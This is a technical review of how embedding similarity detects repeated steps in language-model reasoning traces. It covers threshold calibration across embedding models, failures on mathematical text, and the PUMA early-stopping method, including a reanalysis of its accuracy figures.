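Merging can also hide a real repeat. If a piece contains one repeated sentence and one unrelated new sentence, and their vectors are perpendicular, the average vector is at 45 degrees to that of the original sentence. The similarity is then 0.71, so the same detector misses the repeat.

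Real embedding models do more than average sentence vectors, but some behave similarly. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) built longer texts by joining sentences and measured how close together their embeddings were. Joining different sentences brought the embeddings much closer together than repeating one sentence did. The formula would predict this, because repeating a sentence leaves the average unchanged.

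Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect of length directly. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed the average similarity between comments at each length. They also measured the similarity between random pairs of ordinary, uncut comments.

| Embedding model | Average similarity, from 10 to 150 words | Random pairs of uncut comments |
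|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (not trained to compare sentences) | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 | 0.924 |
| BGE | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 | 0.520 |
| mpnet | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151 | 0.111 |

The exact numbers come from Reddit comments and will not carry over to reasoning steps. But BGE is a popular model built for comparing texts, and its scores rose by 0.16 from length alone. With such a model, a threshold tuned on sentences could be far too low for paragraphs. The mpnet result shows that the problem is avoidable, at least on this kind of text.

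By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model used in several of the studies here, truncates text after 256 word pieces. The reasoning between one "Alternatively" and the next can easily be longer than that, and the embedding then represents only the start of the step.

### Which steps to compare

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of step $t$ in a trace of $N$ steps. The simplest score is adjacent-step similarity, which compares a step with the one just before it:

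$$a_t=\cos(e_{t-1},e_t)$$

A lookback window of $k$ steps takes the highest similarity to any of the previous $k$ steps, and the widest version searches everything written so far:

$$m_t^{(k)}=\max_{\max(1,\,t-k)\,\le\, j\,<\,t}\cos(e_j,e_t),\qquad M_t=\max_{j<t}\cos(e_j,e_t)$$

To get one number for a whole trace, one can average the adjacent similarities:

$$\bar a=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}a_t$$

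Suppose a trace has four steps with two-dimensional embeddings of length 1, so the similarity of two steps is the sum of the products of their embeddings' matching coordinates.

| Step | Embedding | Adjacent step | Previous two steps | All earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | – | – |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | 0.936 | 0.96 |

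This could be a model that starts on one approach, modifies it, tries something unrelated and then returns to the first approach. Step 4 is almost the same as step 1, with a similarity of $0.96\times 1+0.28\times 0=0.96$. But it comes right after the unrelated step 3, so its adjacent similarity is the lowest in the trace. At a threshold of 0.85, comparing only adjacent steps flags nothing, while either longer lookback flags step 4. The two-step window catches it because step 4 is also close to step 2. The average adjacent similarity is 0.56, which doesn't show that the model returned to its starting point.

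Real traces contain such returns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, describe a logic puzzle on which the model Qwen3-8B derived a fact in step 68 and derived it again, in different words, in steps 87 and 88. A detector that compares only neighbouring steps cannot find a repeat 20 steps later. Searching further back can also fail, as it did here, when embedding similarity matched step 88 to step 53, a recap of the puzzle's clues, instead of step 68.

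Widening the window can raise a step's score but never lower it, because the maximum is taken over the same comparisons plus some new ones. At a fixed threshold, a wider window keeps all the existing flags and may add more, both right and wrong. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* compares only neighbouring steps by default because a false flag could contribute to its ending the trace too early. Some training methods average similarity over overlapping windows of text instead of taking a maximum.

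### One similar pair decides the ROSCOE score

Scores of this kind predate reasoning models. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed a set of automatic scores for the short step-by-step answers that models such as GPT-3 wrote at the time. Each runs from 0 (failure) to 1 (perfect). One of them, Repetition-Step, is

$$\frac{1-\max_{2\le i\le N}\,\max_{j<i}\cos(e_j,e_i)}{2}$$

The four-step trace above scores $(1-0.96)/2=0.02$, close to the worst possible score, and this depends only on the similarity between steps 1 and 4. A 100-step trace scores 0 whether one remark occurs twice or all 100 steps are the same sentence.

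This was reasonable for an answer of a few steps, where one repeated step is a sizeable part of the answer. Four steps form only six pairs, but 100 steps form 4,950, and in most long traces at least one of those pairs will be nearly identical. The score would be close to 0 for almost every trace, which would make it useless for comparing them.

Golovneva and colleagues also distinguish repetition from redundancy, which later work often conflates. They define repetition as paraphrasing something from an earlier step, and redundancy as including information that the answer does not require, even if it is true and new. Repetition-Step measures only repetition. To find redundancy, they compare the steps with a reference solution, which a detector does not have for a new question. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) similarly concludes that similarity scores work best on overt repetition and less well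 on a fluent step that contributes little.

### Why similarity rises along a trace

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether traces become more repetitive as they go on. Their benchmark, S1-Bench, has 422 very easy questions in English and Chinese, such as which continent is the largest. They split each trace into 15 segments of equal length, embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and scored each segment by its highest similarity to any earlier segment. R1's responses averaged 646 tokens, so a typical segment had about 40. The score rose along the trace in all four question categories.

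Using equal-length segments prevents later segments from scoring higher merely because they are longer. But later segments are also compared with more predecessors. The second segment has one predecessor and the fifteenth has 14, and the highest of 14 similarity scores is usually higher than a single score.

Suppose the similarity between any two segments is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, independently of the others and of their position. The expected maximum over $n$ predecessors is then

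$$0.3+0.4\times\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 0.50 for the second segment, 0.62 for the fifth and 0.67 for the fifteenth. The curve rises by 0.17 although the trace gets no more repetitive. Real similarities are not independent, which probably makes the effect smaller but will not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues say that changing the number of segments does not affect their conclusions, but this does not rule out the effect, because later segments have more predecessors whatever the total.

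Two simple controls can separate increasing repetition from the effect of comparing later segments with more predecessors. The first compares each segment with the same number of predecessors, for instance the previous three, and leaves out the first few segments. The second shuffles the segments of each trace and recomputes the similarity curve. Shuffling destroys any trend over time but keeps the growing number of comparisons, so only a rise beyond that of the shuffled curve would show that later segments are more repetitive.

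Part of the rise in similarity probably does reflect repetition. In the same study, the first solution took up only a small share of a typical trace, and most of the rest was spent reaching the same answer again. The similarity curve is only weak evidence of this, and it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from repetition.

### How the 0.85 threshold came about

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* also compares each sentence with all earlier ones, but it scores a trace by the share of sentences whose similarity to an earlier sentence exceeds 0.85. A single similar pair therefore barely affects the score. Longer traces should still score somewhat higher even if their style is the same, because a sentence late in a long trace is compared with hundreds of others and is more likely to match one.

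Length does not determine redundancy, though. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest traces of the 12 models, at 5,716 tokens on average, but ranked only seventh when the models are ordered from least to most redundant. Qwen3-4B was near the middle for length but was the most redundant. GPT-OSS-120B was the least redundant. In R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, between 16% and 31% of sentences exceeded the threshold.

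To choose the threshold, the researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.05 and compared the resulting rankings of the models with their own ranking from reading 100 traces per dataset. Agreement was best from 0.70 to 0.85. They chose 0.85, the strictest value in that range, because pairs above it had nearly identical meaning and lower values let in too many false positives. They warn that the best threshold may vary by subject or by the model that wrote the trace.

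Li and colleagues tested individual flags, which this check does not do. Four annotators reviewed steps that a detector had flagged in Qwen3-8B's traces on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems. The detector compared adjacent windows of sentences. The annotators confirmed 62% of its flags as repetition. Of all the repetitions they confirmed across the methods tested, the detector found 45%. Its true coverage is probably lower, since the methods will have missed some repetitions.

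Li and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of tokens as their own method. Both percentages depend on that choice, since a stricter threshold would probably have made a larger share of the flags correct but found fewer of the repetitions.

### Why a threshold does not transfer between embedding models

A threshold that works with one embedding model can be far too low for another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 pairs of everyday sentences, which people had already rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. A cosine threshold of 0.8 gave the following results for five of the models:

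| Embedding model | Pairs that reach 0.8 | Share of those that people also rated 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

A developer who switched from all-MiniLM to gte-base without changing the threshold would go from flagging about a quarter of these pairs to flagging most of them.

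The contrastive training described earlier explains how this can happen. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in its loss by the numerator gives

$$L_i=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big)$$

The loss depends only on differences between similarities. Adding 0.3 to every similarity would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't fix what counts as a high value. The constant $\tau$ controls how large the differences must be. Suppose a text has similarity 0.9 to its true partner and 0.8 to two wrong candidates. With $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 0.55, and training will keep lowering the similarity of the wrong candidates. With $\tau=0.01$, the loss is below 0.0001, so training changes little and unrelated texts can stay at 0.8. E5 was trained with $\tau=0.01$.

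The order of the pairs changes much less from model to model than their scores do. In Tacheny's test, all six models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 against human ratings. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) found the same pattern with 18,785 pairs of idioms from different languages. Two embedding models' scores had a correlation of 0.81, but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs.

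Tacheny therefore proposes calibration. For each embedding model, he fits an increasing curve that converts its cosines into human ratings. After conversion, 79% to 86% of the pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8 were correct, depending on the model. But an increasing curve preserves the order of the scores, so if a necessary step scores higher than a real repeat, it still will after calibration, and no threshold can flag the repeat without also flagging the necessary step. The converted scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it. Ratings of everyday sentences are little help in judging whether a line of algebra adds anything, so a detector for traces would need its own rated pairs of steps.

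Fine-tuning an embedding model also changes the scale of its similarity scores. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* trains its detector to recognise redundant steps and uses a threshold of 0.35. With an ordinary embedding model, a threshold that low could flag almost every step as redundant.

One way to avoid the problem is to do without embeddings. *The cognitive companion* (2026) measures repetition by Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two consecutive steps share divided by the number of different words in both together:

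$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A word-overlap score means the same thing in every system that splits words the same way. *The cognitive companion* calls it a conservative lower bound on repetition in meaning, because it misses paraphrases. For example, "so the total is five" and "hence the sum equals 5" share one of nine distinct words and score 0.11. But the score is not a true lower bound, because it can also be high when nothing repeats. "For n = 3 the remainder is 1" and "for n = 4 the remainder is 0" share six of ten distinct words and symbols and score 0.6, although the second sentence reports a new result.

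## What embeddings capture and miss in mathematical text

Mathematical text is hard for embeddings because changing one symbol can make a true statement false, and equivalent statements can share almost no symbols. A model that relies mainly on topic and wording will therefore flag some new steps as redundant and miss some that are repeated.

### Why a changed symbol moves the vector little

Many embedding models compute a vector for each token and average them. Suppose, as a simplification, that these token vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If one of a step's $n$ tokens changes, the similarity between the old and new versions is

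$$\cos\theta = 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

In a 40-token step, changing a plus to a minus gives a similarity of 0.975. Rewording the step so that 30 tokens change gives 0.25, even if the meaning stays the same. Swapping quantifiers may change only the order of the tokens. "For every x there is a y such that y > x" is true of the whole numbers, and "there is a y such that for every x y > x" is false, but both contain the same words, so a plain average of their token embeddings would give them a similarity of 1.

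Real networks can do better than this because they adjust each token's vector to the tokens around it, so a minus sign could in principle shift every vector in the step. But the network has to learn to do that, and contrastive training does little to teach it when most of the texts in a batch are about other subjects. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, attribute the poor handling of numbers they measured to this kind of training. Bleckmann and Tschisgale (2025), in *Handling Symbolic Language in Student Texts*, note that training data rarely mix prose with formulas.

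The model also embeds each step separately, without access to the step it will be compared with. A person can see that $x^2-5x+6=0$ and $(x-2)(x-3)=0$ are equivalent by multiplying out the second. For the two vectors to coincide, the model would have to represent something like the solutions, 2 and 3, when it embeds each equation.

### Altered problems that score too high

The clearest measurements on mathematical text come from search tests. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) used 15,000 competition problems. A language model wrote equivalent versions of each problem at three levels of disguise, as well as near-misses that resemble the original but pose a different problem. Seven embedding models then searched 117,088 problems for the equivalent version.

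One of the original problems asks for every $n$ such that, for each divisor $d$ of $n$, $d+1$ is either prime or also a divisor of $n$. The table shows how this problem changes at each level, and the best score any of the seven models reached across all the problems.

| Disguise | Change to the example | Equivalent ranked first | Equivalent in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Different letters | 14.8% | 96.9% |
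| Medium | Different notation, such as modular arithmetic | 2.9% | 91.6% |
| Heavy | A story about arranging theatre seats | 0.01% | 53.7% |

The models usually find the right area but rank the wrong problem first, even when the equivalent version differs only in its variable names. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) ran two embedding models on 500 of the problems to see what ranked above the correct result. In 84% to 98% of the failures, the top result was a near-miss written for that problem, and in at least 95% it shared more wording with the query than the correct result did. In one case, a copy of the problem with a single inequality reversed scored 0.860, while the true equivalent, with renamed variables, scored 0.821. A program that flagged everything above 0.85 would flag the altered problem and miss the equivalent one.

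The near-misses are small edits by design, so these failure rates don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary text. A language model wrote both the equivalents and the near-misses, so they may contain mistakes and quirks of style.

In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) used algebra software rather than a language model to produce variants of 1,107 competition problems. Each problem got one equivalent version, usually made by renaming variables and sometimes by rearranging a formula. Each also got an average of 1.9 altered versions, with a different constant, exponent or operator, or with an inequality reversed. A numerical counterexample confirmed that each altered version was mathematically different from the original.

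Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small general-purpose model, ranked the equivalent version first for only 10.9% of the problems. Choosing at random among each problem's own versions would give more than a third, so the model systematically ranks altered text above the equivalent version. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, ranked the equivalent version first for 73.8%. Formatting may have raised that score, because the software reprinted the formulas in the altered versions but only substituted letters in the equivalent ones. The embedding model was tested on the same text and still did far worse.

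This is good evidence that false flags are a real risk in mathematics, at least with an untrained small model. But it comes from problem statements rather than steps in a trace, and swapped quantifiers and changed indices were not tested separately. Those would probably cause the same trouble, but this is an inference from the averaging argument.

### Negation and numbers in ordinary prose

Negation has been studied more outside mathematics. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test in which a sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. But the test also varies word overlap, since negating a sentence adds or swaps a word or two while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. Models could therefore fail the test even if their embeddings capture negation.

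In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the effects of word overlap and meaning. He tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on 20 statements, each paired with a reversal and a faithful restatement. Average word overlap with the original (Jaccard similarity) was about 0.72 for the reversals and 0.06 for the restatements. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal's embedding was closer to the original's than the restatement's was. When reversals and restatements had equal word overlap, the reversal's embedding was farther from the original's in 29 of 36 comparisons.

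The models' embeddings do reflect a reversal, but a large change of wording affects them more. The test set is small and comes from a single project, so the exact counts matter less than the change in the direction of the results. Matching the overlap in wording shows what the vectors contain, but a detector can't match the overlap in the steps it receives. It has to compare lightly edited steps and fully reworded ones on the same scale, and all 180 comparisons made that way came out wrong.

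Numbers are another likely source of false flags, since many traces repeat one calculation with different values. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differ only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passes if the question's vector is closer to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong one's. Thirteen embedding models averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied by number format, from 50% for four-digit whole numbers to 62% for decimals such as 0.8. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, which several studies of reasoning traces use, was near chance in all 18 formats, scoring between 49.0% and 52.5%.

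This test requires the model to recognize that 20 is greater than 15, not just that a number has changed. A vector might encode both numbers and still fail. The result shows that cosine similarity is a poor measure of how two quantities relate. It is weaker evidence that changing a number barely changes the vector.

### Equivalent statements that score too low

The most direct test for missed repetitions is MELD, which Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* It contains 270 pairs of statements that are mathematically equivalent but use the language of different fields. One pair defines the identity map, in set theory as the function that sends every element to itself and in category theory as the arrow that leaves unchanged any arrow it is composed with.

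The pairs cover nine combinations of fields, such as graph theory with linear algebra, and measure theory with probability. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 30 pairs for each combination. The researchers reviewed the pairs by hand and edited them to make the wording less similar, and then GPT-5.5 checked that both statements in each pair were valid and equivalent. The material is at the level of a basic graduate course, so obscurity is unlikely to explain the failures.

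The test embeds all 540 statements and, for each one, ranks the other 539 by similarity. A random ranking would put a statement's partner first 0.2% of the time.

| Embedding model | Partner ranked first | Partner in the top ten | Partner's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8% | 19.3% | 94.7 |
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 10.4% | 48.9% | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 13.7% | 58.5% | 21.4 |
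| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0% | 63.0% | 16.1 |
| harrier-oss-v1-27b | 19.4% | 63.9% | 15.2 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 77.4% | 10.3 |
| MathLeap-Qwen-8B | 27.2% | 78.0% | 9.7 |
| MathLeap-Octen-8B | 28.9% | 77.2% | 9.3 |

Even Octen-Embedding-8B, the best of the existing models in this table, ranks a non-equivalent statement above the equivalent partner three times out of four. A similarity threshold low enough to include those partners would also include the non-equivalent statements ranked above them. When Ye and colleagues plotted the vectors for one combination of fields, the statements clustered by field rather than by equivalence.

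The average rank of 10.3 is less discouraging, since it means that about nine of the 538 wrong statements score higher than the partner. A randomly chosen wrong statement would therefore score higher less than 2% of the time. But neighbouring steps in a trace share a subject and notation, which is also why wrong statements score higher than the partner in MELD. However, MELD's pairs are as dissimilar as the researchers could make them, while a model that repeats itself usually stays within one field. MELD is therefore close to a worst case for missed repetitions, and the rate in real traces is probably lower.

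Ye and colleagues tried to remedy this by training the two MathLeap models on examples built from a library of theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each of the 118,334 examples contained two Lean forms of a statement and a description in English, and about 85% also had a reworded description. Contrastive training moved the embeddings of each statement's forms closer together and those of different statements further apart. This raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's first-place score on MELD by 10 points and Octen-Embedding-8B's by 4, even though MELD contains no Lean, but Octen's share of partners in the top ten did not improve. Both models also got worse at finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians, perhaps because they had become too specialised in formal statements.

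Habibullah and colleagues obtained larger gains by training on pairs like MELD's own. They reconstructed the procedure from its description, used a different language model to write 3,150 training examples, and trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its first-place score on MELD rose by 27 points, to about the level of MathLeap-Octen-8B. It also improved from 84.7% to 90.7% on competition problems that different countries had printed in different languages, which suggests that it learned more than the style of machine-written pairs. Much of the difficulty with rewording therefore seems to come from training rather than from a limit on what a vector can hold.

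The absolute MELD scores are less certain than the comparisons. Habibullah and colleagues got 18.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 34.4% for MathLeap-Octen-8B, both about five points above the published figures. The difference might come from the instruction given to the model, which Ye and colleagues do not state.

### Formulas and their translations into words

A trace often gives a formula and then puts it into words, or the reverse. The second step is a repetition if it matches the first, but it may be a new claim or a correction if it doesn't. Bleckmann and Tschisgale tested whether embeddings can distinguish these cases. They collected 100 expressions from German students' answers to two physics tasks, keeping the students' notation. For each expression, they wrote a correct translation into words and an incorrect one, usually by changing a key word. For instance, the correct translation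 of "v=sqrt(g*r)" begins with velocity and the incorrect one with acceleration.

They scored six embedding models in two ways. The first score is the share of expressions that a model placed closer to their correct reading than to their incorrect one, which was 91% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and between 41% and 71% for the other five. The second score pools all the expressions and gives the chance that a random correct pair (an expression and its correct reading) is more similar than a random incorrect pair, where 0.5 is guessing. OpenAI's model reached only 0.73, and the others scored between 0.50 and 0.64.

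The 91% figure comes from comparing two readings of the same expression, so it isn't affected by some expressions scoring high with everything. A detector applies one threshold to all steps, so the 0.73 from the pooled test is more relevant to it. In that setting, even the best model would flag many wrong readings as repetitions or let many correct ones pass as new.

Three of the six models could not clearly separate the physics expressions from an unrelated phrase, "apple pie recipe". But the researchers tested the expressions without their surrounding sentences, and they regard the results as a lower bound because context should help. In a second experiment, they kept some context and trained a classifier on the embeddings to grade 3,322 short student statements. Its agreement with human graders averaged 0.72 for statements in plain words and 0.60 for those with symbols, on a scale where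 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 17% of the statements contained symbols, so the classifier also had fewer of them to learn from.

### Training against one error can worsen the other

Training the model to push altered versions away from the originals might reduce false flags, but it made results worse when Ye and colleagues tried it with theorems that a language model had subtly changed. They left the altered theorems out of the final training.

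Habibullah and colleagues' experiments suggest one way this can go wrong. They trained the same small Qwen model on several kinds of pairs and tested it on the algebra-software problems described above. They also tested whether it could find real reprints of competition problems in the same language as the original, some nearly identical and some reworded.

| Training data | Equivalent ranked above altered versions | Near-identical reprint found | Reworded reprint found |
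|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 10.9% | 100% | 62.4% |
| MELD-style pairs | 24.7% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 42.4% | 100% | 61.1% |
| The same rewrites plus altered versions | 65.4% | 63.5% | 39.2% |
| Machine-translated rewrites plus altered versions | 80.3% | 100% | 57.9% |

The MELD-style pairs helped a lot with rewording but did little to improve sensitivity to symbols. Adding altered versions to the language model's rewrites improved that sensitivity, but the embedding model then missed more than a third of the near-identical reprints. A repetition detector built on it could miss a step copied almost word for word.

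A likely reason is that the correct match in that training set was always heavily reworded and the wrong one was always a near copy, so the model could succeed by learning to reject near copies. That shortcut would have worked less well on the machine-translated rewrites, which the team made by translating each problem into another language and back, because they stayed much closer to the original wording. The model trained on these rewrites improved on symbols and still matched near-identical reprints. Its lower score on reworded reprints is within the margin of error for 125 queries.

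The altered versions used in training and testing had the same kinds of edit, so the gain might not extend to other edits, such as a swapped quantifier or a changed index. Still, the last row shows that one model can improve greatly on small changes and still recognise repeats. A detector that learns from labelled reasoning steps therefore needs examples of both necessary steps that look like their predecessors and repeats that are nearly word for word.

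## Using step similarity to decide when to stop

A program that reads a trace as the model writes it could end the reasoning at the first step it flags as a repeat. This is risky because a new step in a mathematical argument often has nearly the same embedding as the step before it, so it can be wrongly flagged. PUMA, introduced in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* in May 2026, therefore uses similarity only to choose where to consider stopping. At those points it prompts the model for a trial answer, and it normally stops only if two trial answers agree and the model's confidence in them is high.

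### Training a detector to recognise redundant steps

PUMA first splits the trace at blank lines. It then merges short neighbouring paragraphs that play compatible roles, such as calculation or verification, into steps with a target length of 200 to 1,000 characters. It identifies the roles from simple text cues, which takes almost no computation.

To train the detector, the researchers collected traces from four reasoning models on about 5,100 questions. They showed GPT-5-mini a question, an earlier step and a later step, and asked whether the later one added anything. In the instructions, they defined a step as redundant if it "mainly restates, rephrases, verifies, or loops over information" from the earlier step.

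The word "verifies" is a problem because some checks are essential. Suppose a model solves $\sqrt{x+7}=x-5$ by squaring both sides and gets $x=9$ and $x=2$. Substituting both into the original equation shows that only 9 works, since $x=2$ gives 3 on the left and −3 on the right. This step verifies the previous one, but without it the answer would wrongly include 2. GPT-5-mini could reasonably have given such a step either label.

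Its labels produced about 155,000 redundant pairs. To get more, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite steps labelled as new so that they stayed on topic but added nothing. This produced another 560,000 pairs, so nearly four-fifths of the redundant examples are artificial. The detector may have partly learned how GPT-4o-mini pads text, which may differ from how a reasoning model repeats itself.

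The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the small model that did poorly on altered competition problems, with the contrastive loss described earlier. Each of the 701,641 training examples matched a step with a redundant counterpart and used new steps as the incorrect matches. A high similarity from the tuned model is therefore meant to show that a step adds nothing, not just that it covers the same topic.

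On held-out examples, the redundant step scored higher than the new one 91.3% of the time. Similarity averaged 0.333 for redundant pairs and 0.184 for new ones. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector classified 91.5% of pairs correctly and let 93.58% of the new steps pass.

That last figure means the detector wrongly flags about three in every 50 new steps as redundant. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the 50 is under 4%. It also misses repeats, since the average redundant pair scores below the threshold.

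A flag's reliability depends on how common redundant steps are. GPT-5-mini labeled 3.8 steps redundant for every 26.6 it labeled new. If the held-out pairs had the same mix, the published figures imply that the detector catches about 77% of redundant steps and that 37% of its flags are false. With that mix, a program that never flagged anything would be right 87.5% of the time.

### From a flag to a stop

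PUMA compares each step only with the one just before it. When the similarity exceeds 0.35, it adds a short text that opens an answer box, and the model fills in a trial answer $A$. PUMA computes the confidence $C$ from the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that the model assigned to the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$C=\left(p_1p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

PUMA then lets the model continue until it has collected trial answers at $L$ flagged steps, $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_L$. It stops if

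$$C_{t_1}>\lambda\quad\text{and}\quad A_{t_\ell}=A_{t_1}\quad\text{and}\quad C_{t_\ell}\ge C_{t_1}-\epsilon\qquad\text{for }\ell=2,\dots,L$$

The default settings are $L=2$, $\lambda=0.98$ and $\epsilon=0.03$. Suppose the detector flags step 12, and the model's trial answer there consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.98. The confidence is $\sqrt{0.99\times0.98}=0.985$, which is high enough. If the next flag comes at step 17, the model must give the same answer with a confidence of at least 0.955 to stop reasoning.

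Some traces repeat themselves without ever passing these checks, so PUMA has a fallback called the Loop Breaker. Once a trace is longer than 50 steps, PUMA ends it after $m$ flagged steps in a row if an earlier trial answer had confidence above 0.8. The researchers chose $m$ separately for each model, using 4 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 3 for the 14B version, and 1 for both the 7B version and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia.

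With $m=1$, a single flag is enough to stop reasoning. The detector wrongly flags about one in 16 new steps, so on those two models the fallback acts much like a length limit that takes effect soon after step 50.

Cutting off late repetition may still do little harm. *The Shape of Overthinking*, a study of 6,000 AIME traces from Qwen3-8B, found that isolated early corrections were often compatible with correct reasoning, while serious backtracking more often persisted and clustered late in wrong traces. PUMA's results fit this pattern, since between 53% and 68% of the traces that the fallback cut short gave a wrong answer with or without the cut. But a cluster consists of several revisions, and with $m=1$ a single flag triggers the fallback.

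### Why the answer alone is a poor signal

A simpler system could ignore similarity and stop as soon as the trial answer seems settled. Liu and Wang (2025) tested this in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, drawing a trial answer after each sentence and stopping once a fixed number of consecutive answers matched. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method left accuracy on GSM8K unchanged at 81% but saved only 6% of the tokens. It cut accuracy from 91% to 67% on MATH-500 and from 56.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, fell from 98% to 59% on MATH-500.

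One likely reason is that a single calculation often spans several sentences. The model can give the same wrong guess several times in a row because it hasn't yet reached the result that would change that guess.

The PUMA researchers measured how often such rules stop at a wrong answer. They used five models and five benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond, and 675 olympiad-level mathematics problems from OlympiadBench. They drew a trial answer after every step of each complete trace and found where each rule would first have stopped.

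| Stopping rule | Stops with a wrong answer | Share of those that the full trace later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | 44% | 42% |
| Same answer three times in a row | 64% | 55% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of stops that would have turned a correct final answer into a wrong one, which is roughly 19% for confidence-based stops and 35% for consistency-based ones. The other wrong stops would not have lowered accuracy, because the full trace also ended in a wrong answer. Even with full traces, the five models averaged only 68% across the benchmarks.

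The 44% is also a poor guide to how confidence-based methods do in practice. The best known of these, DEER, looks for points where the model changes direction, such as the word "Wait", and prompts the model for a trial answer there. In the PUMA paper's own runs, DEER's accuracy averaged only 0.6 points below that of full traces. But it saved just 7% of tokens on average once its trial answers were counted, and on GPQA-Diamond it made the Nemotron model use four times as many tokens as a full trace. PUMA's advantage over DEER is therefore mostly that it saves more tokens.

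### What PUMA saves

PUMA reduced token use by 26.2% on average, counting the tokens spent on trial answers. That is a good part of the 41% to 52% of tokens that these models write after first reaching their final answer.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* also reports a small gain in accuracy, but the gain depends on how accuracy is averaged. The paper weights benchmarks equally when averaging accuracy, but weights questions equally when averaging token savings. The table shows the accuracy change with both weightings, recalculated from the published scores.

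| Model | Tokens saved | Accuracy change, equal weight per benchmark | Accuracy change, equal weight per question | OlympiadBench only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.6% | +2.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.9% | +0.9 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 22.3% | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 20.1% | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 28.2% | +0.8 | −0.8 | −2.7 |
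| Average | 26.2% | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The two AIME sets have only 60 of the 1,433 questions but make up two-fifths of the per-benchmark average. On the 7B model, PUMA got three more AIME 2024 questions right, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 points it gained in that average. On OlympiadBench, by far the largest set, accuracy fell for four of the five models.

Differences of this size could easily be chance. The researchers say they averaged their results over three random seeds, which should usually produce fractional numbers of correct answers. Yet every AIME score in their tables matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30, so these look like single runs. The safest reading is that PUMA saves about a quarter of the tokens and lowers accuracy by zero to one percentage point, which would still be worthwhile for many uses.

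Stopping early also made the models faster overall. The 7B model finished its mathematics questions 1.40 times as fast as with full traces, the 14B model 1.28 times and the Nemotron model 1.15 times. The detector took at most 1.1% of the running time. But the Nemotron model took longer on AIME questions with PUMA, for example 11.3 seconds per question instead of 9.8 on AIME 2025, even though it wrote 18% fewer tokens.

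PUMA also works outside mathematics, though it saves less in some areas. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved only 4% of the 7B model's tokens. For LiveCodeBench, the researchers raised the similarity threshold to 0.50, and PUMA saved 18% to 19% of tokens on two models while losing 0.5 to 1.5 points of accuracy. On questions about images, it saved 24% to 33% with the original settings, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points.

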